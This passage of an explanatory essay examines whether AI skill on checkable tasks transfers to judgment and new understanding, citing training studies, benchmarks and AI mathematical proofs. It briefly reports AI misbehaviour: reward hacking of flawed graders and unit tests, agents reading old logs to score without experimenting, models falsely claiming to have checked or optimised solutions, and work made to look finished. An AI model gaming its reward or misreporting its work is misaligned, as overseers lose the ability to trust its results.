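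Huan and colleagues measure transfer as the average relative gain in other areas divided by the average relative gain in mathematics. For tasks that need little reasoning, such as answering questions about a conversation, the result is 29%. It falls to about 5% without CoQA, a test on which the score almost tripled from a very low start. A program can score the answers to every test in the study, so even the 29% figure measures transfer from one kind of checkable task to another.

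The subject matters too. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Domains Interact*, trained copies of a 4-billion-parameter model on 5,000 problems each, from mathematics, science, logic or puzzles. The logic problems involve characters who either always lie or always tell the truth. The gains, in percentage points, were:

| Trained on | Mathematics test | Science test | Logic test | Puzzle test |
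|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 25.7 | 9.0 | 9.0 | 3.8 |
| Science | 20.8 | 27.3 | 3.6 | 2.3 |
| Logic | 24.2 | 13.4 | 76.6 | 3.4 |
| Puzzles | 18.2 | 18.5 | 12.8 | 26.7 |

Almost any training helped with mathematics, but the model became good at logic only by practicing logic problems, after which it scored 98% on the logic test, compared with no more than 33% after training on anything else. Yang and colleagues suspect that the pretraining data contained a lot of mathematics and few logic problems, so training on any subject could bring out mathematical ability that was already there. *From Pixels to Digital Agents* (2026), a survey of training environments, similarly reports strong transfer among mathematics, code and science, which are common in pretraining data, and very little benefit for abstract logic.

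Part of the apparent transfer may come from the model learning to finish its answers and present them properly, which is a real improvement but isn't the same as learning science. Before training, Yang and colleagues' model scored about 40% on the mathematics test. Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Where and What to Reward?*, measured the same pretrained model at 71.6% on the same test. The 31-point difference must come from how the two groups ran the test, and it is larger than any of the mathematics gains in the table. On the science test, which offers four possible answers, Yang and colleagues' model started at about 10%, although guessing should give about 25%. The scoring program probably couldn't read many of its answers. Mathematics training raised its score to 20%, which is still worse than guessing.

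Yin and colleagues checked for this problem in their mathematics results. Correct reasoning in the wrong format accounted for only 1.8% of the untrained model's answers, so better formatting could explain little of the eight-point gain from training. Most of the gain came from fewer reasoning mistakes. Their trained models also beat the untrained one at every number of attempts up to 32. This is consistent with the results of Yue and colleagues, whose untrained models sometimes needed hundreds of attempts to catch up.

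New training can also damage a skill the model already has. In Yang and colleagues' experiment, a model trained only on science scored 38.3% on the science test. Its score fell to 25.4% after further training on mathematics, but a model trained on mathematics before science scored 40.8%. Training on a mix of subjects gave better results in some of them. A model trained on mathematics, science and logic together scored 95% on logic, compared with 88% for one trained on logic alone.

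### Conversation and writing

For work that no program can score, developers can use a reward model, a rubric or a critic trained on examples of expert work. All three replace an exact check with an estimate of quality.

Yin and colleagues compared what a model learns from checkable and open-ended tasks. They trained copies of the same model on 5,000 prompts each, using the same method, and changed only the prompts and the source of the reward. In one run, the model solved competition mathematics problems, and a program rewarded answers that matched the key. In another, it answered open-ended chat requests, and a reward model scored each reply without seeing a correct answer. Other runs used the reward model on mathematics alone or on a mixture of mathematics and chat.

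They then tested the models on mathematics (MATH500), short programming tasks (HumanEval) and conversation (AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard). In the conversation tests, an AI judge compares each reply with another model's, and the score reflects how often the judge prefers the tested model's reply.

| Training | MATH500 | HumanEval | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining only | 71.6% | 58.5% | 4.3% | 26.5% |
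| Mathematics, scored by a program | 79.8% | 82.9% | 29.9% | 64.2% |
| Mathematics, scored by the reward model | 78.8% | 81.1% | 34.3% | 65.8% |
| Half mathematics, half chat, scored by the reward model | 78.6% | 81.1% | 54.0% | 76.6% |
| Chat, scored by the reward model | 79.2% | 82.3% | 61.2% | 79.4% |

Training on mathematics made the model much better at conversation. It produced 71% of the gain that chat training did on Arena-Hard, and 45% on AlpacaEval 2. These shares may overstate how much judgment carried over, because a model that has only been pretrained often doesn't behave like an assistant, and almost any reinforcement learning may teach it to give a complete and orderly reply.

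Training on more checkable questions didn't close the remaining gap. Another model of the same size, which other researchers had trained on 230,000 checkable questions from many subjects, scored 30.3% on AlpacaEval 2 and 65.0% on Arena-Hard, almost the same as after training on 5,000 mathematics problems. The AlpacaEval 2 score rose with more chat training, from 34.8% with 1,000 prompts to 46.4% with 3,000 and 61.2% with 5,000, although the larger sets also came with more training steps.

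Chat training improved performance in mathematics almost as much as mathematics training did, even though no program checked answers during chat training. This may be because the reward model can partly recognise correct reasoning. The result also fits the idea that a short period of reinforcement learning mostly brings out what the model learned in pretraining.

The pattern held for an 8-billion-parameter model and with a different AI judge, though the second judge's scores were lower and the differences smaller. Chat training also made replies longer, but the gap on Arena-Hard was about as large after adjusting for length and formatting. The experiment can't show whether people would agree with the judges. The Center for AI Safety's AI judge, for example, accepted two to three times as much freelance work as people did. Replies in the experiment were also limited to about 3,000 tokens,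 so the results provide little evidence about long projects.

The evidence from creative work is thinner and points to weaker transfer. *Playing with Words, Improving with Rewards* (2026) rewarded small models for solving word-association puzzles. The models then improved somewhat at understanding jokes and metaphors, writing stories and finding unusual solutions to practical problems, none of which resembled the puzzles. The largest model's gains were consistent but modest. In one test, the trained model reasoned for much longer than the original but broke the rules 17 times, compared with 7 for the original.

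Long reasoning is one of the habits that models develop when they train on checkable tasks. *R2-Write* (2026) compared models that reason before they answer with similar models that don't. Reasoning improved scores on two writing benchmarks, but much less than it improved scores in mathematics.

*Escaping the Verifier* (2025) trained models directly on poetry, using expert poems as examples and a learned critic to grade the models' poems. The best model won 25.0% of comparisons with the expert poems, well short of the roughly 50% expected if its poems were as good as the experts'. Models trained only to imitate expert work won at most 5.9%. The best model also began to plan its themes and style before writing.

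### What happens when the grader is wrong

A grader for hard-to-check work measures only part of what people want. Suppose a developer trains a model to propose experiments and uses a rubric with five questions:

- Does the proposal state a hypothesis?
- Does it discuss earlier work?
- Does it include a comparison?
- Does it estimate the cost?
- Does it mention what could go wrong?

An AI judge answers five yes-or-no questions about a proposal, and the share of yes answers becomes the reward, so four yes answers score 0.8. This reward can teach a model to write complete proposals, which is useful. But a complete proposal for an experiment that isn't worth running can still score 1.0, because none of the questions covers whether the experiment is worthwhile. Adding a question such as "Is this a good idea?" would cover that, but the reward would then depend on the AI judge's own judgment.

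Training also makes small faults in a grader more serious, because the model produces more of whatever the grader overrates. Suppose honest work scores 0.6 and is really worth 0.6, while some trick scores 1.0 and is worth nothing. At first, one attempt in 100 uses the trick, and each round of training multiplies the odds of using it by 1.5. These numbers are invented, but the pattern is general:

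| Rounds of training | Attempts that use the trick | Average score | Average real quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 0.60 | 0.59 |
| 6 | 10% | 0.64 | 0.54 |
| 12 | 57% | 0.83 | 0.26 |
| 20 | 97% | 0.99 | 0.02 |

A developer who looks only at the score sees steady improvement while the work becomes worthless. Early in training, the score still roughly matches the real quality, which is why DeepSeek used its reward model only briefly. A grader that would fail over a long training run can therefore work well over a short one. This limits what Yin and colleagues' results can show, because each run lasted only 60 steps.

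Programs can be bad graders too. In *All of Jesse Hoogland's Comments + Replies*, Hoogland blames cheating on programming tasks on crude rewards such as unit tests (small automatic checks of parts of a program), and suggests having an earlier model check during training whether the new one is really doing the work. That would probably catch obvious tricks such as stored answers, but would help less with a research proposal whose weakness the earlier model can't detect either.

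### AI research as a test

AI research combines work that a program can score, such as making code run faster, with choices that may take months to prove right or wrong. If skill at the first kind of work carries over to the second, AI systems that excel at programming should also be getting better at choosing and interpreting experiments.

Greenblatt thinks relatively little of the research at AI companies consists of tasks that need no new ideas and take few resources to check. Examples include writing a faster version of an experiment from exact instructions and building a simple internal tool. Most other research requires either tests that take a lot of resources or a fair amount of judgment to find an idea, set up the experiment and interpret the result.

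Greenblatt has tried to automate small AI safety projects with the same kind of scaffold he used for his software trials. At first, Claude Opus 4.5 often skipped large parts of the task. Better instructions and a better scaffold mostly fixed that, and poor judgment then became the main obstacle. The AI made bad choices or mistook weak results for good ones. It could still complete fairly straightforward work that would take a person between a day and a few weeks. Greenblatt often made up for its poor judgment by having it do a project much more thoroughly, which included a lot of work of little value.

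This is what one would expect if models carry over habits rather than judgment. But the evidence is one researcher's experience, and he suspects that badly chosen training rewards cause some of what looks like stupidity. A model that has learned to make its work look finished might ignore a weakness it could have detected.

A small independent study, *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), had a similar result. In two case studies, Kirgis and colleagues gave AI agents research questions from unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. Two cases are too few to estimate a success rate, and researchers may be hard on someone else's answer to their own question. But experts judged finished research here, which tests transfer more directly than a benchmark score does.

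The companies' own figures are less independent but cover more work. Anthropic reports a 52-fold speed-up on a task where AI has to make training code run faster and a program can measure the result, but it has found no sustained doubling of its overall progress. Faster code is only one part of research. A part that AI did 52 times as fast would have to account for about 51% of the original total time for the whole to go twice as fast. The two findings are therefore compatible, and they suggest that success on a scored task is weak evidence of how fast the work around it goes.

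In September 2026, OpenAI announced that by its own measurements it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people direct it and set the priorities. People had to step in on more than half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range. If that was still true in October, when OpenAI estimates that agents completed 35% of such tasks, the agents completed fewer than 18% without help. The definition also leaves the choice of questions to people, so meeting it is weak evidence that a system has good judgment.

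AI may be able to speed up research considerably without better judgment. Greenblatt expects AI to need at least several more years to match the best human experts at choosing experiments. But he believes much current progress comes from fairly uninteresting research, which very fast engineers with ordinary judgment could do. He raised his probability that AI will fully automate AI research by the end of 2028 from around 15% to a little under 30%, partly because of the models' success on large software projects.

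Epoch AI's list of AI research tasks could help researchers track whether AI's judgment is catching up with its programming skill. The list tries to separate choices that require judgment, such as whether to use a training method on a larger scale, from more routine work, such as watching a training run for faults. Each task is rated by how much of it AI can do. A rating of 2 means AI speeds up parts of a task that a person mostly does, and a 4 means AI completes most of the task under supervision. If the ratings for choices rise soon after those for programming, that would suggest that skill carries over, unless developers had also begun to train models on such choices. The ratings are Epoch AI's subjective estimates, so researchers would also need to measure performance on the individual tasks.

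A controlled experiment would be more convincing. Researchers could give one copy of a model extra training on checkable mathematics and code, and another copy the same amount of further pretraining. Both copies would then propose experiments in a field that neither had practised, and experts who didn't know which copy had written which proposal would rate them. The researchers would also run a random sample of the proposed experiments, because experts can be wrong about which ideas will work. If only habits carry over, the first copy's proposals should contain fewer errors but lead to no better discoveries. If judgment carries over too, they should also lead to better discoveries.

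## What evidence would show understanding rather than good scores

If training on mathematics led a model to propose better experiments, that would show transfer, but people could still disagree about how the model did it. It might have formed new ideas, or learned so many existing ones that it could usually find one that fit. A result helps decide between these explanations only if a system that can generate new understanding is much more likely to produce it than a system that has only learned other people's results.

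Fluent conversation is weak evidence by this standard because the training data contain so much of it, as Benson-Tilsen's missing update showed. The standard also applies to failures. The table below uses invented numbers, and its last two columns give the factor by which an observer should multiply the odds that a system has generators after it passes or fails a test.

| Test | Chance of passing with generators | Chance of passing without | After a pass | After a failure |
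|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy puzzle | 95% | 60% | × 1.6 | × 0.13 |
| Well-designed test | 80% | 10% | × 8 | × 0.22 |
| Famous open problem | 5% | 0.1% | × 50 | × 0.95 |

Almost any system with generators can solve an easy puzzle, so failing one is strong evidence that a system lacks them, but passing is only weak evidence that it has them. Most brilliant people fail to solve a famous open problem, so an AI's failure to solve one is almost no evidence that it lacks generators. Solving one is strong evidence that it has them, provided that absorbed results alone are very unlikely to be enough. The two sides disagree mostly about whether that chance is as low as 0.1%.

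### Withholding a concept from training

Benson-Tilsen proposed a direct test while discussing his 2023 essay with readers. Researchers would remove everything about angular momentum from a model's training data but keep material on ordinary momentum and rotation. They would then give the model some examples and see whether it could answer new questions about angular momentum.

The angular momentum of a ball circling on a string is mass × speed × length of string, and it stays the same if someone pulls the string in. A 1-kilogram ball moving at 2 metres per second on a 1-metre string speeds up to 4 metres per second when the string is pulled in to half a metre. A model given a few such problems might learn that the product never changes. It would be more impressive if the model then used the same quantity to work out how much faster a comet moves when it is nearest the sun than when it is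 farthest away.

Benson-Tilsen contrasted this with a category such as "red and smaller than a microwave". He expected that a model could learn the category from two lists of objects, but only by combining ideas it already had.

A reader later predicted that a reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before answering, would spot the useful quantity. Benson-Tilsen said this wouldn't surprise him much and admitted that he had specified the test badly. Physicists worked on angular momentum long before anyone developed the cross product, the operation that textbooks now use to define it. Leaving the cross product in the training data would give away part of the answer, but researchers couldn't remove it without also removing a lot of other physics.

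Removing everything written after a certain date is simpler. El País' *El test de Einstein* (2026) describes a proposal by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, to train a system on human knowledge up to 1911 and see whether it discovers general relativity, the theory of gravity Einstein completed in 1915. Hassabis expects AI to pass this test within ten years. *The Einstein Test* (Benrimoh, Harel and colleagues, 2026) proposes judging AI by whether it can independently rediscover known breakthroughs.

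A 1911 training cutoff may be too late to test whether a model could discover general relativity. *LLMs can't jump* (Zahavy, 2026) distinguishes three kinds of reasoning: deduction applies a rule to a case, induction infers a rule from many cases, and abduction proposes a cause for a surprising result. Zahavy thinks language models are good at deduction and induction. They can also choose the most likely of several known causes, as a doctor does when diagnosing a patient, but he argues that they can't invent a cause nobody has described.

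Zahavy concedes that a model could probably derive general relativity from Einstein's assumptions, according to The Decoder's *Language models can't spark scientific revolutions, but world models might*. He thinks the hard part was reaching those assumptions, starting from Einstein's thought that a freely falling person feels no gravity. Einstein had that thought in 1907 and soon published the principle behind it. A model trained on texts up to 1911 could have read about the principle and passed a test of deriving general relativity by deduction alone. A cutoff of 1904 would better test whether a model can reach the assumptions itself.

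A failure with the earlier cutoff would mean very little. Newton's theory fitted the data extremely well, and astronomers explained a small anomaly in Mercury's orbit by proposing an undiscovered planet, Vulcan. Zahavy argues that an AI that learns by reducing its errors would have done the same. Researchers could ask the model for a new theory of gravity, but every hint would reveal part of what Einstein had to work out himself.

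Several groups have trained models only on old texts. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) compares how well such models predict text from before and after their cutoff dates. The measure is bits per byte, the average number of bits needed to store each byte of text (roughly one letter) using the model's predictions, so a lower number means better predictions.

| Model | Parameters | Cutoff | Earlier text | Later text | Ratio |
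|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TimeCapsuleLLM | 1.2 billion | 1875 | 1.650 | 1.960 | 1.19 |
| GPT-1900 | 3.3 billion | 1900 | 1.455 | 2.038 | 1.40 |
| TypewriterLM | 7.2 billion | 1913 | 1.235 | 1.604 | 1.30 |
| Talkie-1930 | 13 billion | 1930 | 1.138 | 1.605 | 1.41 |
| Llama 3.1 | 8 billion | 2023 | 0.855 | 1.214 | 1.42 |

All five models predict later text less well than earlier text. TimeCapsuleLLM has the smallest relative increase in prediction error, but it was also the worst of the five at predicting earlier text, so the small increase isn't evidence of foresight. Llama, a modern model, is the best predictor in the table and has the largest relative increase. Later text contains new names and events that even a model with excellent understanding couldn't predict, so this measure is a poor test of whether a model can form new concepts.

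Machine Heart's *Can a Pre‑1930 Language Model Infer Einstein's Relativity?* reports that the Talkie-1930 team, led by Alec Radford, David Duvenaud and Nick Levine, also gave the model programming tests and compared it with a twin trained on modern text. The twin is a useful control because if both models fail a test, they may be too small for it. Programming is a better subject than relativity because nobody had built an electronic computer by 1930, whereas many people had written about Einstein. Researchers still have to make sure that no later text has leaked into the training data, for example through a modern introduction to an old book.

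According to Popular Science's *This AI thinks it's the 1800s*, language models can't write about breakthroughs that haven't happened yet, because they choose words according to what is likely given their training data. This assumes the answer to the question the test is supposed to settle. The same reasoning would suggest that models can't solve open problems in mathematics, but they have solved many.

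Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of the AI company Hugging Face, suggested a test that works with the largest current models. Wolf would give a model the background to a discovery made after the model's training data ends and see whether it generates the right questions. But ideas often circulate in talks and drafts for years before a discovery is official, so the training data may already contain them.

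*AInstein*, by Mishra, Sahu and colleagues, describes landmark discoveries as puzzles without their technical terms and asks models to reconstruct the solutions. A model may still recognise the discovery behind the puzzle. Heavier disguises can make a puzzle unclear even to people. In an experiment on stacking coloured blocks, models failed almost completely when researchers replaced the ordinary words with unsuitable ones or random strings, but *LLM Generality is a Timeline Crux*, a 2024 essay, points out that people would hardly have understood those versions either. OpenAI's o1-preview later did much better on both the plain and the disguised puzzles, which the essay treats as significant evidence that language models can reason generally.

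### Learning the rules of an unfamiliar world

Researchers can build a small world that nobody has seen instead of hiding an old discovery. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of simple games without instructions, so players have to play to find out the rules and how to win. People can solve all of the games. When the ARC Prize Foundation released the test in March 2026, the best AI score was below 1%. Claude Opus 5 reached 30% in July, and GPT-6 Astra reached 62.7% in September. On the same day, Astra scored 99.9% with different software around it, as the foundation reported in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026).

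The foundation calls this software a harness, another word for a scaffold. Its Standard harness treats every company's models alike, so the foundation uses the 62.7% for comparisons. The other harness let Astra use OpenAI's features for managing what stays in its context window. Since the model was the same, much of its trouble in the Standard harness probably came from losing track of what it had learned rather than from being unable to work out the rules.

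People who think AI is improving at unfamiliar tasks can point out that a person playing a long game might also take notes. A sceptic can reply that someone had to design the AI's note-taking system, and that deciding what to remember is part of learning.

The rise from under 1% to 62.7% took only six months. Anyone who said in March that a high score would show real understanding should take the result seriously. But games are short, easy to score and easy to produce in large numbers, which makes them ideal for reinforcement learning. If OpenAI trained Astra on thousands of similar games, its score is much weaker evidence of how it would handle something truly unfamiliar. Benson-Tilsen could also object, as he did to "connect the dots", that the model only has to find which of its existing concepts apply. The ARC Prize Foundation doesn't claim that Astra is AGI.

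Tests from other organisations can show whether the skill extends beyond one kind of game. ARIA, a British research funding agency, has AI agents investigate simulated worlds and work out their hidden rules (ARIA, 2026). In early runs, agents that could see old logs sometimes looked for previous attempts instead of doing their own experiments, so they could get a high score without discovering anything.

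ARIA runs each model three times in each world and keeps the best result, which is a better measure of what an agent can sometimes do than of what it usually does. On a second benchmark, ARIA runs each model and setup 50 times to measure how much the results vary.

The most informative score on a test like ARC-AGI-3 is the first one, recorded before any company has had time to train for the test. The models of March 2026 failed almost completely on that measure. A fair comparison would require giving Astra an equally unfamiliar type of test.

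### Using the same concept in different ways

A person who can define a concept can usually also recognise examples and produce new ones, so an exam may ask only for the definition. Mancoridis, Weeks and colleagues (2025), in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, tested whether the same is true of AI. They asked models to define literary techniques, ideas from game theory and psychological biases, and then to use them. The models gave correct definitions about 94% of the time but often failed to apply the concepts. One model correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme but completed a poem with a word that didn't rhyme. When asked about the word, the model recognised that it didn't rhyme.

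This test meets the standard better than asking for a definition. A system should seldom contradict itself if it applies one concept everywhere, but it may do so often if it has learned definitions and examples separately. People also contradict themselves, so researchers need to ask people the same questions before saying what is unusual about the models.

A study by Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, looked for a concept that training had never named. They trained a model on simulated orbits, and it learned to predict the planets' positions well. But when they trained it further to predict the forces on the planets, its answers didn't follow Newton's law of gravity:

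force = G × m₁ × m₂ ÷ r²

Here G is a constant, m₁ and m₂ are the two masses and r is the distance between them. If the distance doubles, the force falls to a quarter, whether the objects are planets, moons or apples. The Algorithmic Bridge's *Harvard and MIT Study* distinguishes Newton's explanation from Johannes Kepler's earlier work, which described the orbits without explaining them. The model had learned something closer to Kepler's description.

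The experiment shows that a system can make excellent predictions without learning the law behind them. It is weak evidence about large language models, because this model was small and was trained only on orbits. Its training rewarded accurate positions and gave it no particular reason to find a general law. A large model can recite Newton's law because the law appears in thousands of textbooks, so reciting it doesn't show understanding. Researchers would learn more by asking the model to use the law in an unusual situation, or by testing it on a law they had invented.

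Both studies used models from 2025 or earlier, so their results may not hold for current ones. A newer test by Hector Zenil of King's College London and colleagues is based on the mathematical theory of randomness, in which a sequence is random if no short rule generates it. For example, 010101 follows a short rule, so it isn't random. An ideal system would predict everything that isn't random. Nautilus' *Looking for Signs of Intelligence in Chatbots* (2026) reports that some newer models did worse on this test than older ones, which gives some reason to think progress has been uneven.

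Flawed tests can also produce low scores. The News International's *Is AI ready to rewrite our understanding of physics?* reports that researchers at Yale and elsewhere examined 250 AI answers marked wrong on physics benchmarks and found only 12 real physics errors. Many questions were ambiguous or had incorrect reference answers. After the researchers removed faulty questions from one benchmark, a leading model's score rose from about 32% to 94.4%. The higher figure covers only the 54 remaining problems and counts a problem as solved if any of four attempts succeeds. John Sous, one of the Yale researchers, expects AI to do extremely well on any well-defined problem, but he is less sure about research that starts with something confusing and needs a new model to explain it.

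### New results in mathematics

An open problem has no published answer for a model to remember, so solving one looks like better evidence of understanding than any exam score. In 2026 Google DeepMind reported that its AI had solved nine problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, two of which had been open for 56 years, according to IO+'s *Three major breakthroughs that AI helped make possible* (2026). Liam Price, an amateur, used ChatGPT to solve another Erdős problem, which was 60 years old. Nautilus credits the AI with the main logical breakthrough.

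Claude Opus 4.6 solved a problem that the computer scientist Donald Knuth had worked on for several weeks. Willison (2026) quotes Knuth praising the result as an advance in "creative problem solving" and saying he would have to revise his opinions about generative AI.

In September OpenAI announced a much bigger result, about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. Mathematicians had wondered for about 90 years whether the equations can break down for a fluid that starts out moving smoothly. *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (OpenAI, 2026) presents an AI-generated proof that they can. The problem is one of seven that each carry a million-dollar prize from the Clay Mathematics Institute.

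OpenAI also published the proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every logical step. In October a team led by Anders Hansen of Cambridge found that the Lean version doesn't match the written paper, as Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) explains. Hansen thinks the Lean code does contain a solution. OpenAI says its models may have produced two different proofs.

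OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* (2026) released 722 more manuscripts in October, many with Lean proofs. The company warned that results without Lean proofs could contain errors. At a meeting later that month, many leading mathematicians complained that AI companies were releasing papers almost no one could understand and keeping other details secret.

Verification has gone further for a result on Yang–Mills theory, which physicists use to describe three of the four fundamental forces. OpenAI's model produced a claimed proof that the theory has a sound mathematical basis, which is half of another million-dollar problem. Five outside physicists checked that the roughly one million lines of Lean code address the right question, and in November they accepted the result. But they don't claim to fully understand the 1,147-page written proof, according to Mint's *AI has proved that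 a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*.

On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns how prime numbers are spread out. Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* (2026) reports that James Maynard of Oxford was 98% or 99% certain the proof was correct, but that nobody outside the team had yet reported confirming that the statement in the code is the real hypothesis. Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations* says that specialists in computer-checked mathematics had certified the proof. The two articles may be describing different checks, since a computer can confirm the logic before anyone has compared the statement with the original problem.

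### Why a new proof is still a checkable task

People can check a proof they have never seen before. To prove that the sum of two even numbers is even, someone can write the numbers as 2a and 2b and note that 2a + 2b = 2(a + b). A program can confirm this step using only the rules of algebra. Lean can check a proof of a famous conjecture in the same way, though it may have a million such steps. People still have to check that the statement Lean verified is the one they wanted to prove.

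An AI system can therefore produce new results in mathematics while still doing the kind of work that best suits AI training. Because Lean can identify a successful proof, a system can also make many attempts at one problem. Even if each attempt had only a 1 in 10,000 chance of success, 10,000 independent attempts would have a 63% chance of producing a proof.

OpenAI used 10,000 agents for 88 hours on Navier–Stokes, according to The Week's *Proof*. If they all ran the whole time, that adds up to about 100 years of running time. Critics called the method brute force, but most random combinations of mathematical steps lead nowhere, so the agents must have been good at choosing promising ones. Still, the amount of computing matters in interpreting the result. The 0.1% in the earlier table might be right for one attempt by a system without generators and far too low for a million attempts.

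Lean also can't distinguish a good concept from a useless one, because it accepts any definition that is formally correct. Benson-Tilsen similarly noted that a short program could print endless definitions of the form "a space in which every subset with property P also has property Q". Some of them would be new and perhaps even useful. He would be impressed if a model had been the first to come up with something like curvature, a concept mathematicians use in many fields.

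A new theory in physics is much harder to check. Science 2.0's *AI Cannot "Solve" Quantum Gravity Or All Of Physics* (2026) points out that a theory can be mathematically consistent and still describe some other universe. General relativity accounted for the known anomaly in Mercury's orbit and also predicted that the sun would bend starlight twice as much as a Newtonian calculation suggested. Astronomers tested this prediction during an eclipse in 1919 and have confirmed it many times since.

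In November 2026 the physicist Venkatesa Chandrasekaran published an 83-page proposal for a theory of quantum gravity, which would reconcile gravity with quantum mechanics. He worked on it extensively with GPT-6 Astra, using about 400 million tokens. IO+ reports that the physicist Jonathan Oppenheim found problems caused by AI and that Peter Woit, another critic, called the work a publicity stunt. A program could check some of the calculations, but it couldn't show that gravity works as he proposed.

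### Who supplied the ideas

A correct proof can still leave doubt about whether the AI had the important idea. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Alpöge had been working on Navier–Stokes for months before OpenAI announced its proof. They say the proof contains material copied from their unpublished work, for which they had also used an OpenAI model. *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* (Howlett, 2026) reports that OpenAI has denied all such allegations. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) called the result massive but controversial.

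The model's proof, even if correct, is weaker evidence of understanding if the model had access to the crucial step. Alpöge and Buckmaster published their own 79-page paper in November, claiming that, according to the equations, a calm fluid can reach infinite speed without any outside force. Their proof depends on a numerical certificate that they hadn't yet released.

Alpöge has been more specific about who did what on the Riemann hypothesis. He chose the approach and steered the work towards a simpler version of the problem that he already understood. Claude then "far outpaced" him and supplied key steps, some of which he doesn't yet fully understand. Claude therefore did more than carry out his instructions, but the choice of direction, which requires judgment, was at least partly his.

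The Yang–Mills proof builds on methods that the mathematician Tadeusz Balaban developed in the 1980s. Edward Witten, who helped write the official version of the problem, believes ten mathematicians like Balaban could have finished the proof by the 1990s. If he is right, the AI may have needed enormous technical skill and persistence more than a new concept. Witten thinks the other half of the problem, known as the mass gap, has no comparable earlier work to build on, and he guesses that a solution is "pretty far off". An AI solution to the mass gap would therefore be better evidence of generators.

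Anthropic faced a similar dispute in biology. In September it said that Claude had helped to discover a new enzyme system. The New York Times reported in *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026) that a group in Copenhagen had studied the system for four years and says it had shared its findings with Claude. A full record of what the group told Claude, and what Claude suggested afterwards, would help to divide the credit, which can't be done from the finished result alone.

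### Sotala's puzzles

In a spring 2025 essay, *Surprising LLM reasoning failures make me think we still need qualitative breakthroughs*, Kaj Sotala described many easy tasks that models surprisingly fail. One was a sliding puzzle with six pieces and three empty squares on a 3 × 3 board. Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote that it had checked its solution several times, although pieces vanished and reappeared along the way. GPT-4.5 gave a 30-move solution and called it the shortest, but the puzzle can be solved in 15 moves.

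Claude found the 15-move solution when Sotala began by asking how one might solve such puzzles in general. It named a suitable method, then wrote and ran a program. It had the knowledge but hadn't applied it without a hint. Other failures were in fiction, such as a story in which a character left an item in her jacket, put the jacket in a closet and later touched the item in her pocket.

Sotala concluded that the models apply familiar patterns without looking closely enough at the problem. He expected companies to fix the failures once they read about them, and wrote that success on all his examples would provide "zero evidence" that a model could reach AGI. He argued that training can teach a model any listed task, so success on those tasks does not show that the model can cope with unlisted ones, as an AGI must.

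One commenter replied that people also generalise badly. If researchers teach students a puzzle and then change the names and appearances, the students often fail to use what they learned. Another commenter, who had written *LLM Generality is a Timeline Crux*, pointed out that newer models had soon disproved many earlier claims about what language models can't do. Sotala answered that he expected models to learn each listed task but keep failing at other, equally simple ones.

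If no success ever counts as evidence, it is hard to see what would refute this view. By the rules of probability, if failing a puzzle makes it less likely that a system can generalise, passing must make it at least slightly more likely. In the earlier table, a pass on an easy puzzle multiplied the odds that the system can generalise by about 1.6. Sotala can still be right about his published examples. If a company trained a model on them, the model would probably pass whether or not it could generalise, so a pass would leave the odds unchanged.

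His argument doesn't apply to new puzzles of the same kind. With the table's numbers, and if the results are independent, ten passes on puzzles that no company had seen would multiply the odds by about 99. Success on the old puzzles is harder to interpret. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini solved the sliding puzzle soon after the essay appeared. According to a commenter, o3 did so by writing a search program. This could mean that the model had learned to choose a suitable method by itself, an ability Sotala had found missing.

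Sotala had been 70% confident that reasoning models wouldn't change the overall picture. During the discussion he lowered this to 30% at most, after thinking of general habits that might prevent many of the failures, such as asking whether anything in a story contradicts an earlier part. He also said he would reconsider if generalisation began to improve with model size at the earlier rate.

Sotala also predicted in the essay that models would keep improving in mathematics and programming but would produce few novel results and generalise poorly outside those fields. The results of 2026 count against the prediction about novelty. Whether models will generalise poorly to other fields is still open.

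### Criteria to agree on in advance

People usually start arguing about moved goalposts after an AI has succeeded. El País complains that people stopped treating chess, Go and conversation as signs of intelligence once machines had mastered them. Two sides that disagree about whether an AI understands can avoid this argument by writing down, before a test, how likely they think it is to pass. If one side says 40% and the other 2%, a pass favours the first by a factor of 20. If both say 40%, the result favours neither side and they should look for another test.

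In 2024, *LLM Generality is a Timeline Crux* gave a 60% chance that the next generation of models, with Python and repeated attempts, would reach the prize level on the original ARC test. It also gave a 65% chance that the current approach would eventually do original AI research. The essay acknowledges that the research forecast has no precise definition, so people could keep disagreeing about whether it came true.

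Some tests could have a definite result that both sides accept:

- **Unseen puzzles.** A sceptic writes 100 puzzles that most adults can solve and keeps them secret until the test. People and models get the same instructions and tools. A model passes if it does as well as the people and its mistakes aren't noticeably stranger.
- **A withheld concept.** Researchers train two large models in the same way, one of them without a chosen concept and everything that depends on it. The model without the concept has to work it out from examples and then use it in a different kind of problem. The other model shows whether a system of that size could solve the problems at all.
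- **A discovery after the cutoff.** Experts choose a discovery made after a model's training data ends and write down which hints they will give before they see any answers. The model may not search the web.
- **A prediction in science.** An AI proposes a theory that makes a measurable prediction different from the accepted one, and independent groups later confirm it.

Each test also needs a fixed amount of computing and a complete record of human help. Otherwise a failure could mean that the system had too little computing, and a success could lead to another dispute over who deserves credit.

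None of these tests fully matches what Benson-Tilsen has said would change his mind. A reader suggested counting a concept from a language model if more than 10% of people in a field used it or a widely cited paper relied on it. Benson-Tilsen roughly agreed, but said he would be much more alarmed by a model that produced concepts as good as a human scientist's about as often. He also came to think that models might soon form some limited kinds of concepts, so a single example wouldn't settle the question for him.

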